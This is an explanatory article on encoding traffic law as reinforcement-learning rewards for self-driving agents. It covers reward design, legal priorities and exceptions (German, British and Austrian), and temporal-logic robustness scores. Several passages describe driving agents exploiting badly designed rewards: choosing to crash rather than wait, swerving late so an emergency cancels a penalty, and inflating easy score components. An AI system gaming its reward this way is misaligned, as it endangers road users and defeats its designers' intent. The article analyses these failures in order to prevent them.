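# Traffic rulebooks as rewards for self-driving agents: encoding legal priorities and exceptions for reinforcement learning

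## Background: learning to drive from rewards, and where traffic rules come in

A traffic rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority among them. The order determines what a self-driving car should do when it cannot obey every rule at once, and each rule is written so that a computer can score how badly a stretch of driving breaks it. Engineers first used rulebooks to specify the behaviour of cars that plan their movements by calculation. Researchers have since used them to train cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Traffic law fits this method awkwardly because it ranks its rules and lifts some of them in particular situations, while a learning program gets a single number after each move.

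### How an agent learns to drive

The agent is the program that learns. At each of many short time steps, it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. In many driving systems the action is a direct command to the steering, throttle and brake, but it can also be coarser. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the agent observes a picture of the road from above, 128 pixels square, which shows the road layout, the car, any obstacles and the planned path. Its action is a sideways offset from that path, and a conventional controller then steers the car along the resulting curve.

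The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that picks an action from each observation. A trajectory is the sequence of positions, speeds and headings that the car passes through as it follows a policy, along with the movements of other road users wherever a rule concerns them. The rewards along a trajectory add up to the return, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return. The designers must therefore express everything they want through the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

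Most training methods also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Bogdoll and colleagues set γ to 0.997. Their agent gets 60 points for reaching the end of the test stretch back in its proper position on the road. If the end is 100 steps away, those points are worth about 44 now.

Many driving agents use a second network, the critic, to estimate V, the discounted total reward still to come from a given state. After each step, the training program computes r + γV(next state) − V(current state). If the result is positive, the step turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the program makes that action more likely in similar situations. Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 for the spot behind an obstacle and 12 for the spot beside it, and moving out gives a reward of −1.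 With γ = 0.997, the result is −1 + 0.997 × 12 − 10, or about 0.96, so the policy shifts a little towards moving out. Over many thousands of steps, these small shifts let the final reward influence the earlier decisions that led to it.

### Simulated roads and recorded traffic

An agent that learns this way will crash many times before it drives passably, so researchers mostly train in simulation. A common choice is the open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). It calculates the physics, renders the camera images and moves the other cars and pedestrians, which try to avoid the agent's car. It also supplies ground truth, meaning facts that no camera delivers directly: the share of the car's footprint that lies in a wrong-way lane or on the pavement, the state of the traffic lights, the local speed limit, and the exact position and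 size of every moving object. Ground truth is important for traffic rules because a training program can read directly whether the car is over a line, which a car on a real road has to work out from its sensors.

Researchers don't have to use these facts to teach an agent the law. In the first CARLA experiments, the learning agent drove for 10 million steps, or roughly twelve days of non-stop driving at ten frames a second, and was free to ignore speed limits and traffic lights throughout.

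Recorded datasets, by contrast, show how real drivers behave. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from a drone that hovered beside German motorways at six sites and filmed about 420 metres of road at each. Software extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video, with errors of around ten centimetres, and people annotated the lane markings and speed limits by hand. The drivers did not know they were being filmed. The dataset includes 5,600 complete lane changes, but each vehicle stays in view for a median of only 13.6 seconds, and all the filming took place in daylight and good weather.

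Recorded traffic does not respond to the agent. If the agent brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind it still follows its recorded path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for refining driving models after their initial training, calls this kind of test open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. The survey treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence only, because open-loop tests cannot show how small errors build up or whether a car can recover from them.

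### A blocked lane and a solid line

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 CARLA scenes of a two-way street where an object blocks the car's lane and a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one. In each scene, the object is somewhere along an 80-metre stretch. German rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in some cases, such as when the lane is blocked. The next section covers the legal details.

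The car has four options. It can stop and wait, perhaps for ever; drive into the obstacle; squeeze past inside its own lane, if there is room, with very little clearance; or cross the line, pass the obstacle in the oncoming lane and return. A competent human driver checks for oncoming traffic and takes the last option. The driver sets aside the rule about the line, but only for as long as the obstacle makes that necessary, and still follows the rule against collisions. A reward meant to teach this behaviour has to encode which rule can be set aside and when.

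### Why hand-made rewards fall short

Most driving rewards encode neither legal priorities nor exceptions. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and conformity with traffic rules, and found that most papers add them up. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is also a sum, with four parts: the distance gained along the lane, the speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a penalty that grows with distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty for success, a crash or leaving the road.

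A sum of this sort assigns a penalty to each kind of bad driving, and the agent learns to minimise the total. In an invented example, a reward deducts 1 point for every step at a standstill and 200 points for a collision, which ends the episode. Without discounting, waiting for more than 200 steps brings a larger penalty than driving into an obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting forever is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points, so the agent does better to wait. With a factor of 0.997, it is about 333 points, so the agent does better to crash at once. The choice between waiting and crashing therefore depends on the discount factor, a technical setting that nobody chose with safety in mind. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an agent may choose to hit a static obstacle because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for the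 collision.

Knox and colleagues tested published rewards for a similar fault. They compared two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash the higher return, because the progress made over half the journey outweighed the collision penalty. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward gave a higher return for leaving it parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would have earned more than staying parked with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where the comparison is unfair, and all of them date from 2020 or before. The result is still hard to dismiss,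 because the test is simple and the people who designed the rewards had evidently not run it.

Raising the penalty for collisions is the obvious fix, though too large a penalty may teach the agent not to drive at all. In the comparison experiments in *DriveMind* (2025), agents trained on penalties alone slowed almost to a halt, because a stationary car incurs none. The reward therefore needs a term for progress, and someone has to balance it against the other terms. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they did this had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues return to the blocked car and conclude that new weights may ease the problem but do not fully solve it. They attribute much of the problem to safety terms that register only the collision itself and ignore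 the risk that comes before it. This also affects the car that squeezes past, because a reward that deducts points only on contact treats a clearance of five centimetres the same as a clearance of a metre.

Another weakness is that a deduction for distance from the lane centre is the same whether the lane ahead is clear or blocked. Suppose that crossing the line to pass a vehicle loses the agent L points in such deductions and gains it P points in progress. The agent will learn to cross whenever P is larger than L. If passing a parked van and overtaking a slow tractor offer the same P, no value of L will make the car pass the van but stay behind the tractor. The two cases differ in the reason for crossing, which the reward does not take into account.

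Some designs rule the manoeuvre out altogether. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) examined about 100 papers that use CARLA and list five in which an unintended crossing of a lane marking ends the episode as a failure. If the program counts every crossing as unintended, an agent can never learn that crossing can be useful. The survey also suggests that traffic law plays a small part in reward design. It lists some seventy papers whose reward includes a collision term, and seven with a term for infractions such as running a red light.

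One reason for the neglect may be that it is hard to put a number on obeying the law. When Knox and colleagues tried to sketch a reward term for it, they found that the penalties for breaking the law come in incompatible units: fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison. They also noted that someone would have to encode each region's driving laws. In the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the rule terms covered basics such as keeping to the lane and the speed limit. None of the papers provided for relaxing a rule, and none adapted its reward to the driving context.

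Later work has changed the form of these rewards more than how people choose them. Reinforcement learning now often refines a model that has first learned to imitate human drivers, and Yang and colleagues report that designers still usually set the weights for this refinement by hand. They add that an agent can raise a combined score by exploiting an easy component, and that the score can hide trade-offs among safety, progress, comfort and rule compliance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses finely tuned coefficients, such as 3.0 for a collision, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0038 for keeping to the lane centre.

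*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a newer form of reward that multiplies terms instead of adding them. The reward for progress at each step is multiplied by factors for driving quality, each at least 0.1, with some further deductions for near-critical situations. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole return for that 3.2-second stretch is replaced with −5. This is an improvement for the blocked car, because waiting earns about 0, which is better than −5, so the car has no incentive to ram the obstacle. A careful pass through the oncoming lane can still earn something. However, the factors cover only the drivable area, lane centring, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort, and not whether the car had a lawful reason to leave its lane.

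### From specification to reward

Rulebooks rank rules by priority instead of giving each a numerical weight. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, present them as a way to choose the lesser evil, such as crossing a line to avoid an obstacle. Abouelazm and colleagues recommended them in the 2024 review as a basis for better rewards. They also described a forerunner from 2018, a learning agent by Li and Czarnecki that considered four goals in strict order, with a hand-tuned threshold for each.

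Rulebooks came from industry. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) to specify how the self-driving cars that nuTonomy was developing should behave, and left the choice of trajectory to a separate planner. From 2021 researchers worked on turning ordered requirements into rewards that an agent could learn from. In 2024 Bogdoll and colleagues built a small rulebook into a driving agent's reward and trained the agent on the blocked lane. In 2026 Dagda, Asodia and colleagues used checks based on the UK Highway Code to fine-tune a large model that turns camera images and text into driving commands (*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*).

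## How traffic law ranks and overrides its own rules

Manas and colleagues call it a lesser evil for the blocked car to cross the line, which implies that the car breaks one rule to keep a more important one. Bogdoll and colleagues treat the crossing as an exception, which implies that the car breaks no rule. The two descriptions call for different rewards, and which is right depends on the country.

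Traffic law has several ways to settle a conflict between rules. Orders from one source can override orders from another, as when a police officer waves drivers through a red light. A rule can contain its own exceptions. A driver who breaks a rule to avert a serious danger can plead necessity. Some conflicts are only apparent, because one of the two "rules" is advice.

### Officers, lights, signs and general rules

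Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013, last amended January 2026), explicitly rank rules by source. Police officers' signals and instructions take precedence over all other orders and rules (section 36). Traffic lights take precedence over right-of-way rules and signs (section 37), and traffic signs take precedence over the general rules of the road (section 39).

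Section 37 places lights above priority signs only, so a green light does not cancel a speed limit or a solid line. Austria's equivalent, which the legal website JUSLINE reproduces, is broader and gives arm signals and lights precedence over both traffic signs and road markings. The German regulations also rank some signs against each other. For example, temporary yellow markings cancel white ones, so drivers can legally cross an old solid line where a road crew has moved the lane.

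Countries also differ on whose signals count. Swiss rules, in a copy from Kantonspolizei Thurgau, require drivers to follow signals even from private individuals who are averting a danger or sorting out a difficult traffic situation. A driver could therefore have to obey a passer-by who waves cars around a crashed lorry.

If a German police officer waves the blocked car across the line, the officer's instruction temporarily replaces the marking, so the driver who follows it is not choosing the lesser of two violations. But Section 36 does not release the driver from the duty of care, so the driver must still wait if a cyclist is approaching in the other lane. Similarly, Section 11 requires a driver who has priority to give it up when the traffic situation demands it.

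The duty not to harm or endanger others is in section 1, among the general rules, which rank below signs. A rulebook that copied the legal ranking literally would therefore place this duty below a no-parking sign. The ranking by source determines which instruction a driver should follow when two conflict, not how important each rule is.

### Exceptions inside a rule

An exception is a case in which the law itself lifts a rule. In Germany, a red light means stop, but where a sign with a green arrow is mounted beside the red lamp, a driver may turn right after stopping if this neither hinders nor endangers anyone. The arrow adds a condition to what the red light requires, rather than making the right turn more important than the red light.

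Britain has a much longer list of exceptions for the solid line. *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016) requires a driver next to a double white line to keep to the left of it if the nearer line is continuous. The driver may cross only if it is safe and necessary for one of eight purposes. Five of these are to enter premises or a side road, to pass a stationary vehicle, to avoid an accident, to obey a uniformed officer or a traffic warden, and to respond to circumstances outside the driver's control. The other three are to overtake a bicycle, a horse being ridden or led, or a working road maintenance vehicle with the right sign on its rear, provided it is moving at no more than 10 mph.

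The parked van is on this list as a stationary vehicle, but a tractor is not on it at any speed, so a driver behind the slow tractor normally has to stay there. A plain penalty for leaving the lane could not distinguish the two cases. A reward that follows British law must therefore depend on what kind of thing is ahead and how fast it is moving.

Most drivers know the rule from the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Rule 129 of the Code lists exceptions for premises, side roads, stationary vehicles and slow traffic, but it omits the regulations' exceptions for accidents, circumstances outside the driver's control and directions from officers. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, rule 129 provides no exception, because a tree is not a stationary vehicle. The regulations probably provide one, because the tree is outside the driver's control. A checker built only from the Code would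 therefore report a violation where there is probably none.

Countries can also reach the same result by different legal routes. In Germany, an officer's instruction outranks the line, whereas in Britain following the instruction is one of the exceptions to the rule about the line. The situation on the road looks the same, so the engineer has to read the provision to find out whether it sets a ranking or an exception.

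### Necessity

Lawmakers cannot list every emergency in advance, and the defence of necessity covers some of the cases they left out. JUSLINE's *RS UVS Oberösterreich 1996/03/06 VwSen-103532/2/Bi/Fb* (1996), a headnote stating the legal principle applied in an Austrian decision, summarises the country's provision on administrative offences. Under that provision, an act that fits the definition of an offence goes unpunished if necessity excuses it or, as a separate ground, if the law commands or permits it.

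Austrian tribunals have applied the excuse of necessity narrowly. In JUSLINE's *RS UVS Kärnten 1995/03/31 KUVS-395/1/95* (1995), a driver admitted speeding past a car that had stopped illegally at the roadside, but argued that heavy traffic and poor visibility on a bend had made the speeding necessary. The tribunal disagreed and limited necessity to conflicts of rights and duties that involve grave danger to the driver or someone else.

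Drivers also lose the defence if they caused the predicament themselves. One driver crossed a solid line after failing to notice where it began, then cited another traffic rule as an excuse. The Austrian Administrative Court rejected the excuse because the driver was to blame for the situation (JUSLINE, *RS Vwgh 1991/10/2 91/03/0186*, 1991). A tribunal likewise rejected the defence of a motorcyclist who used the hard shoulder to escape a motorway jam because exhaust fumes under the helmet were causing nausea. The rider knew this tended to happen and had set out when jams were likely (JUSLINE, *RS UVS Niederösterreich 1996/01/31 Senat-KO-95-410*, 1996).

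The boundary between necessity and exception varies by country. British regulations list avoiding an accident among the lawful reasons to cross a solid white line. German criminal law has a form of necessity that justifies an act instead of merely excusing it, so a driver who succeeds with this defence has not acted unlawfully. Necessity still differs from an exception, whose conditions a programmer can read in advance, because someone must weigh the harms in the particular case and decide whether a less harmful option was available.

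### Binding duties and advice

British law uses "must" for duties and "should" for warnings and advice. Where the nearer of two lines on the road is continuous, a driver must keep to the left of it. Where the nearer line is broken, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* contain only a warning that vehicles should not cross unless the driver can see that it is safe. Another schedule of the same regulations also uses "should" for "advisory road markings". The Highway Code prints MUST in capitals and cites the law that imposes the duty.

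Advice can still affect what a binding duty requires. Rule 126 of the Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads. Rule 144 forbids driving without due care and attention, and the police enforce the offences of careless and dangerous driving against people who follow too closely. A driver who leaves a gap of 1.9 seconds departs from the advice but isn't necessarily breaking the law, while one who leaves 0.3 seconds probably is. A reward that ignores the advice misses this connection, but one that penalises both drivers equally treats the advice as a legal limit.

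Sorting provisions by keyword doesn't reliably separate binding rules from advice. Rule 127 of the Code, on the broken centre line, reads "Do not cross it unless you can see the road is clear". It contains neither "must" nor "should" and cites no law. In Germany, the status of a painted arrow depends on nearby markings. Arrows alone recommend getting into lane, but where lane lines separate them, drivers must follow their arrow at the next junction.

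*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law and sorts them into mandatory and prohibited behaviour. The system first works out which provisions apply to a situation, so it could represent an exception as a limit on when a prohibition applies. It has no class for advice, which must be either treated as binding or left out.

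### May the blocked car cross?

German law is less clear about when a driver may cross a solid line than engineering researchers assume. Bogdoll and colleagues cite a driving-licence website for the exception that their agent learns, but the official entry for the solid line, sign 295 in the second annex to the StVO, does not contain it. Vehicles must not cross the line, even partly, and where it separates oncoming traffic they must stay to the right of it. The exceptions in the entry concern lines at the edge of a carriageway or a special path. For example, a driver may cross one to reach a driveway that has no other access.

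Under section 6 of the regulations, a driver passing an obstacle on the left must let oncoming vehicles through unless signs give the driver priority, watch the traffic behind when pulling out, and signal when pulling out and moving back. This section governs how to pass, but it does not lift the ban on crossing a solid line. If the two conflicted, the line would take precedence under the ranking by source, because markings count as traffic signs and section 6 is a general rule.

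The German regulations are instead meant to prevent the problem. Drivers may not park beside a solid line unless at least three metres remain between the vehicle and the line, which is enough for a car to get past. A lane is therefore usually blocked because someone has parked illegally, broken down or lost a load. The driver behind then needs another legal basis for crossing the line, such as a police officer's instruction, temporary markings or necessity. Necessity looks like a weak argument if waiting would only cause a delay. A court might also read into the rule an exception that its wording does not contain.

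In JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1968/1/19 2Ob393/67, 2Ob114/78, 2Ob307/99g* (1968), Austria's Supreme Court allowed drivers to cross a solid line if there is no other way past an obstacle. They must take very special care, which can mean giving warning signals or having someone guide them. The headnote lists later decisions from 1978 and 1999, so the principle has lasted. The Administrative Court held that this exception did not apply in JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 1986/10/23 86/02/0097* (1986), where a driver in a line of cars moving at 15 to 20 km/h had crossed with the whole vehicle. It held that being startled by a car leaving a parking space would be no reason to do so.

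According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1972/4/14 2Ob262/71* (1972), a driver in Austria who can pass only by going beyond the middle of the road must be certain that they will not endanger or hinder oncoming traffic. If there is any doubt, the driver has to wait.

Britain gives the clearest permission. A car may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is safe and necessary, and rule 129 adds that the road must be clear. The exception does not apply if the car has enough room to pass safely inside its lane. The word "necessary" probably also has to rule out passing a queue at a red light, since those vehicles are stationary too. A program that checks only whether the vehicle ahead is stationary would let the car overtake the whole queue in the oncoming lane.

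Waiting can also be legally risky. The British regulations forbid stopping on a stretch of road with these double lines unless circumstances outside the driver's control prevent the driver from proceeding. This exception covers a car waiting for oncoming traffic to pass, but it less clearly covers an overcautious agent that stays behind a parked van for ten minutes beside an empty lane.

### What this means for a violation score

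Suppose a rule about the line scores one point for each second the car spends across it, and passing the obstacle takes four seconds. The correct score is 0 in Britain if the conditions of the exception are met, and 0 in Germany if a police officer has told the driver to cross. If the driver crosses a line that remains in force because every other option would break a more important rule, the correct score is 4, though crossing may still be the best option. Only this last case works like the priority order in a rulebook, where both rules continue to apply and the planner compares how badly each option breaks them.

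The score of 4 is worth keeping even where a country's law treats necessity as a full justification. Necessity applies only when there is no milder way out, and a score that rises with time spent over the line gives the agent an incentive to look for one.

Treating a lawful crossing as a violation teaches the agent the wrong behaviour. If a lawful crossing scores 4, squeezing past the van with five centimetres to spare scores better on this rule, because the car never touches the line. Any count of violations will also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

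The opposite mistake is to give a score of 0 whenever crossing the line is the only way to avoid a collision. An agent could then score higher by approaching the obstacle too fast to stop and swerving across the line at the last moment, because the emergency cancels the penalty. Under the Austrian decisions on self-inflicted predicaments, drivers cannot use an emergency they caused as an excuse. To apply the same principle, a scoring program has to check the car's trajectory from well before the swerve to determine how the emergency arose.

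A lawful exception also suspends only the rule it applies to. While the car is in the oncoming lane, the program must still score it on yielding, signalling and keeping a safe distance. Some conditions of the exception are easy to compute, such as the British limit of 10 mph. The law gives no number for "safe" or "necessary", so whoever encodes the rule has to choose one.

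## Writing a traffic rule as a formula a computer can score

Before a computer can score a rule, someone has to replace the rule's words with measurable quantities. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German motorways in four steps. They collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty that many countries base their traffic laws on), court decisions and a legal commentary. They then restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, listed the facts it depends on, and combined those facts into a formula. Reinforcement learning needs a fifth step, which turns the formula into a score.

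The first rule on the list, R_G1, comes from section 4 of the StVO. A driver must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Later work has kept using the rule as a test case, including *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions.

### Predicates and connectives

A predicate is a statement about the scene that is true or false at each moment. R_G1 uses four: another vehicle is in the car's lane, it is in front of the car, it is cutting in, and the car is keeping a safe distance from it. Maierhofer and colleagues define all four using positions, headings and speeds. Two vehicles are in the same lane if their outlines touch a common lane. The other vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. It is cutting in if it straddles two lanes, one of which the car occupies,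 and is heading sideways towards the car's path.

The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) build formulas from the predicates. An "if … then" statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. A car alone on the road therefore complies with R_G1, because no vehicle is in front of it.

### Adding time

Linear temporal logic adds operators for the order of events. "Always p" means that p is true at every moment from now on, and "eventually p" means that it is true at some moment. "p until q" means that q eventually becomes true and p is true at every moment before then, as in "the car stays behind the line until the oncoming lane is clear". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote German traffic rules in this logic in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020).

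The basic operators of linear temporal logic don't measure elapsed time, so *TR2MTL* (2024) classes the logic as unsuitable for rules about durations. Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to each operator, such as "eventually, within 3 seconds". Signal temporal logic has the same intervals but is built on measured quantities, such as a gap in metres, so it can score how far a rule is met or broken as well as whether it is met. The difference between the logics shrinks if time advances in fixed steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, for example, "within 3 seconds" can be written as "now or at one of the next 30 steps". *SanDRA* similarly rewrites metric rules in linear temporal logic.

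Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic with true-or-false predicates. They also use two operators that look backwards. "Once, in the last 3 seconds, p" means that p was true at some moment in that period, and "previously p" means that it was true at the moment before. With these, R_G1 reads:

Always [(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ once in the last 3 s (cutting in ∧ previously ¬ cutting in)) → safe distance]

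The innermost bracket is true only at the instant a cut-in begins, when the vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. "Once" keeps this true for the next three seconds, and "not" makes the rule's condition false during that time. The car then has three seconds to restore the gap after another driver cuts in. A car that changes lanes and ends up too close to the vehicle ahead gets no grace period, just as Austrian courts do not excuse drivers for situations they created.

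The last predicate compares the gap with a calculated minimum:

safe distance = v²/2b − w²/2c + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, b and c are the maximum braking rates of the car and the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which gives the car extra room. The third is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the minimum distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

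### From a verdict to a margin

Robustness is a signed number that is positive when a formula is satisfied and negative when it is broken. For a comparison such as "the gap is larger than the minimum", it is the difference between the two. The connectives and operators then follow simple rules:

- "Not p" reverses the sign.
- "p and q" takes the smaller of the two values, because a car that has to meet two conditions has only as much margin as the tighter one leaves.
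- "p or q" takes the larger value.
- "Always p" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually p" the largest.
- "If p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", so it takes the larger of q's value and the negative of p's.

A predicate with no natural margin gets a very large positive value when true and a very large negative value when false. For "p until q", the computer considers each moment at which q could come true and takes the smaller of q's value at that moment and p's lowest value before it. The robustness of the formula is the largest of these results.

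In the following invented example, the car drives at a steady 30 m/s while the vehicle ahead slows slightly and then speeds up again.

| Time (s) | Speed of vehicle ahead (m/s) | Gap (m) | Minimum (m) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 29 | 13.5 | 14.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 12.0 | 16.7 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 29 | 10.5 | 14.0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 10.0 | 11.1 | −1.1 |
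| 5 | 31 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 |

The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the lowest value in the last column, −4.7 metres, which gives a violation score of 4.7. This lowest value occurs at 2 seconds, even though the gap is wider then than at 4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead is slower and would need less road to stop.

Now suppose the vehicle ahead began to cut in at 0 seconds. The exception covers the readings up to and including 3 seconds, so only the breach at 4 seconds remains, and the violation score drops from 4.7 to 1.1.

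A yes-or-no check on the original trajectory returns only "violated", as it would for a car that was five centimetres too close for a tenth of a second or one that tailgated for a minute. An agent that learned from this check alone would get no reward for reducing a violation unless it eliminated it entirely.

Another option is to add up the shortfalls over time. With one reading per second, the trajectory in the table scores just under 10 metre-seconds. A second car that keeps its distance except for one reading at which it is 6 metres too close is worse by robustness, at −6 against −4.7, but better by the sum, at 6 against nearly 10. Robustness also gives the agent no reason to recover quickly, because it depends only on the worst moment. A sum does reward a quick recovery, but it can let a small shortfall outweigh a large one if the small one lasts long enough. Ten minutes at 10 centimetres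 below the minimum distance comes to 60 metre-seconds, six times the score of the trajectory in the table.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses both choices. The score for clearance from other vehicles is the largest shortfall at any moment. The score for staying on the correct side of the road is the area of the car's outline on the wrong side, added up over time. The blocked car's score would therefore rise the farther it moves over the line and the longer it stays there. The researchers also adjusted some scores by hand. For example, the area of the car outside the drivable part of the road stops growing once the whole car has left it, so they added a term for the car's distance to the road.

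They then tested how much these definitions matter, using 92 scenarios in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories. The original definitions agreed with the human choice in 80.97% of comparisons. Adding up clearance shortfalls instead of taking the largest changed only six verdicts and left the agreement almost the same. Checking only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole outline, changed 69 verdicts and lowered the agreement to 78.95%. The benchmark applies clearance only after more important rules, which may explain part of the difference between the two changes. Still, an engineer might make the second change for convenience, and it would record no violation when a car crosses half a metre over a solid line to pass a van.

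Robustness is also hard to interpret when a rule mixes units. The minimum of a 2-metre distance and a 5 m/s speed difference has no physical meaning until someone decides how many metres count the same as one metre per second. Training adds a practical problem, because an agent receives a reward at each step, but the robustness of "always" is final only when the trajectory ends.

### Carrying an exception inside a formula

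R_I2, another of the motorway rules, forbids a car to drive faster than the traffic in a lane to its left. The law relaxes this when the traffic on the left is moving slowly, as long as the car passes it at only a slightly higher speed. Maierhofer and colleagues put the exceptions after the arrow:

Always [(other vehicle to the left ∧ car faster) → ((queue ∨ slow traffic ∨ congestion) ∧ speed only slightly higher) ∨ broad-marking exception ∨ ramp exception]

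The broad-marking exception applies when a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles. The ramp exception applies when a car is on an access ramp beside a main carriageway where traffic is flowing freely. Since "or" takes the larger value, the robustness is positive if any one exception holds.

The formula still needs numbers. A vehicle is in a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are driving at no more than 60 km/h. Slow traffic and congestion are defined the same way, but with limits of 30 and 10 km/h. "Slightly higher" means by less than 20 km/h. If the left lane is moving at 50 km/h, the car may pass at 65 but not at 75. If the left lane speeds up to 65 km/h, the exception no longer applies and the car may not pass at all. A lawyer would read the three traffic terms as separate situations, but with these settings any vehicle in slow traffic or congestion is also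 in a queue, so testing only for a queue would give the same result.

A formula can also omit a condition that is in the rule's text. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) use the robustness of such rules as a reward. Their description of R_I2 includes the limit to a slightly higher speed, but their printed formula omits it, so a car could pass a stationary queue at 130 km/h without breaking the rule as formalized.

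For the blocked car, a formula for part of the British exception might look like this:

Always [over the line → once in the last T seconds (stationary vehicle ahead ∧ too little room in the lane ∧ oncoming lane clear)]

The formula needs "once" because when the car is halfway past the van, the van is beside it and no longer ahead. A formula that tested only the present moment would report a violation in the middle of a lawful manoeuvre. But T does not come from the law, and setting it too short makes a careful driver who passes slowly break the rule, while setting it too long lets the car linger in the oncoming lane after it has passed the van. The formula checks for oncoming traffic only at the start of the manoeuvre, so a separate rule has to cover the rest.

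### Notations for permissions and conditions

Adding an exception to a temporal formula means rewriting the formula. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by keeping a rule and its exceptions separate. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. An action is prohibited if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. "Defeasible" means that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic.

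Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to Australian law in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (2023). They published their encoding of Queensland's rule 141 in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Australians drive on the left, and the rule generally forbids overtaking on that side. One line of the encoding forbids overtaking on the left unconditionally. Seven others each permit it in a certain case, such as when the vehicle ahead is turning right and signalling. Further lines give each permission priority over the prohibition. Without them, the prohibition and the permission would conflict, and the logic would conclude neither. These priorities encode exceptions, so a driver who uses a permission commits no violation.

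Separate lines make an encoding easier to compare with the statute, which can reveal mistakes. For example, Rule 141 allows drivers to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely. The encoding reuses a predicate about overtaking safely in a marked lane, but this part of the law does not mention marked lanes. On a road without lane markings, the program could forbid a manoeuvre that the law permits.

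In a simulated example, the program checked whether a car could overtake a long vehicle on the right. The relevant rules contained 38 basic statements, which the program checked against simulator data every 0.05 seconds. At the moment the researchers examined, it prohibited overtaking because no fact established that the car had a clear view of approaching traffic. When they added that fact, the program permitted overtaking. The logic outputs only whether an action is permitted or prohibited, so an agent cannot use it to measure whether it is getting closer to compliance. A designer could use the logic to decide which rules apply and robustness to measure how well the car follows them.

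Chan, Li and colleagues extend the approach in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* by adding time to obligations that exceptions can override. They also allow the person responsible for an action to be someone other than the person who carries it out. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, also extends the approach, by having advisers supervise a learning agent and weigh reasons for and against applying a rule. Their reasoning allows for exceptions to exceptions. On the blocked road, for instance, the parked van might lift the ban on crossing the line, and a police officer signalling the driver to wait would restore it.

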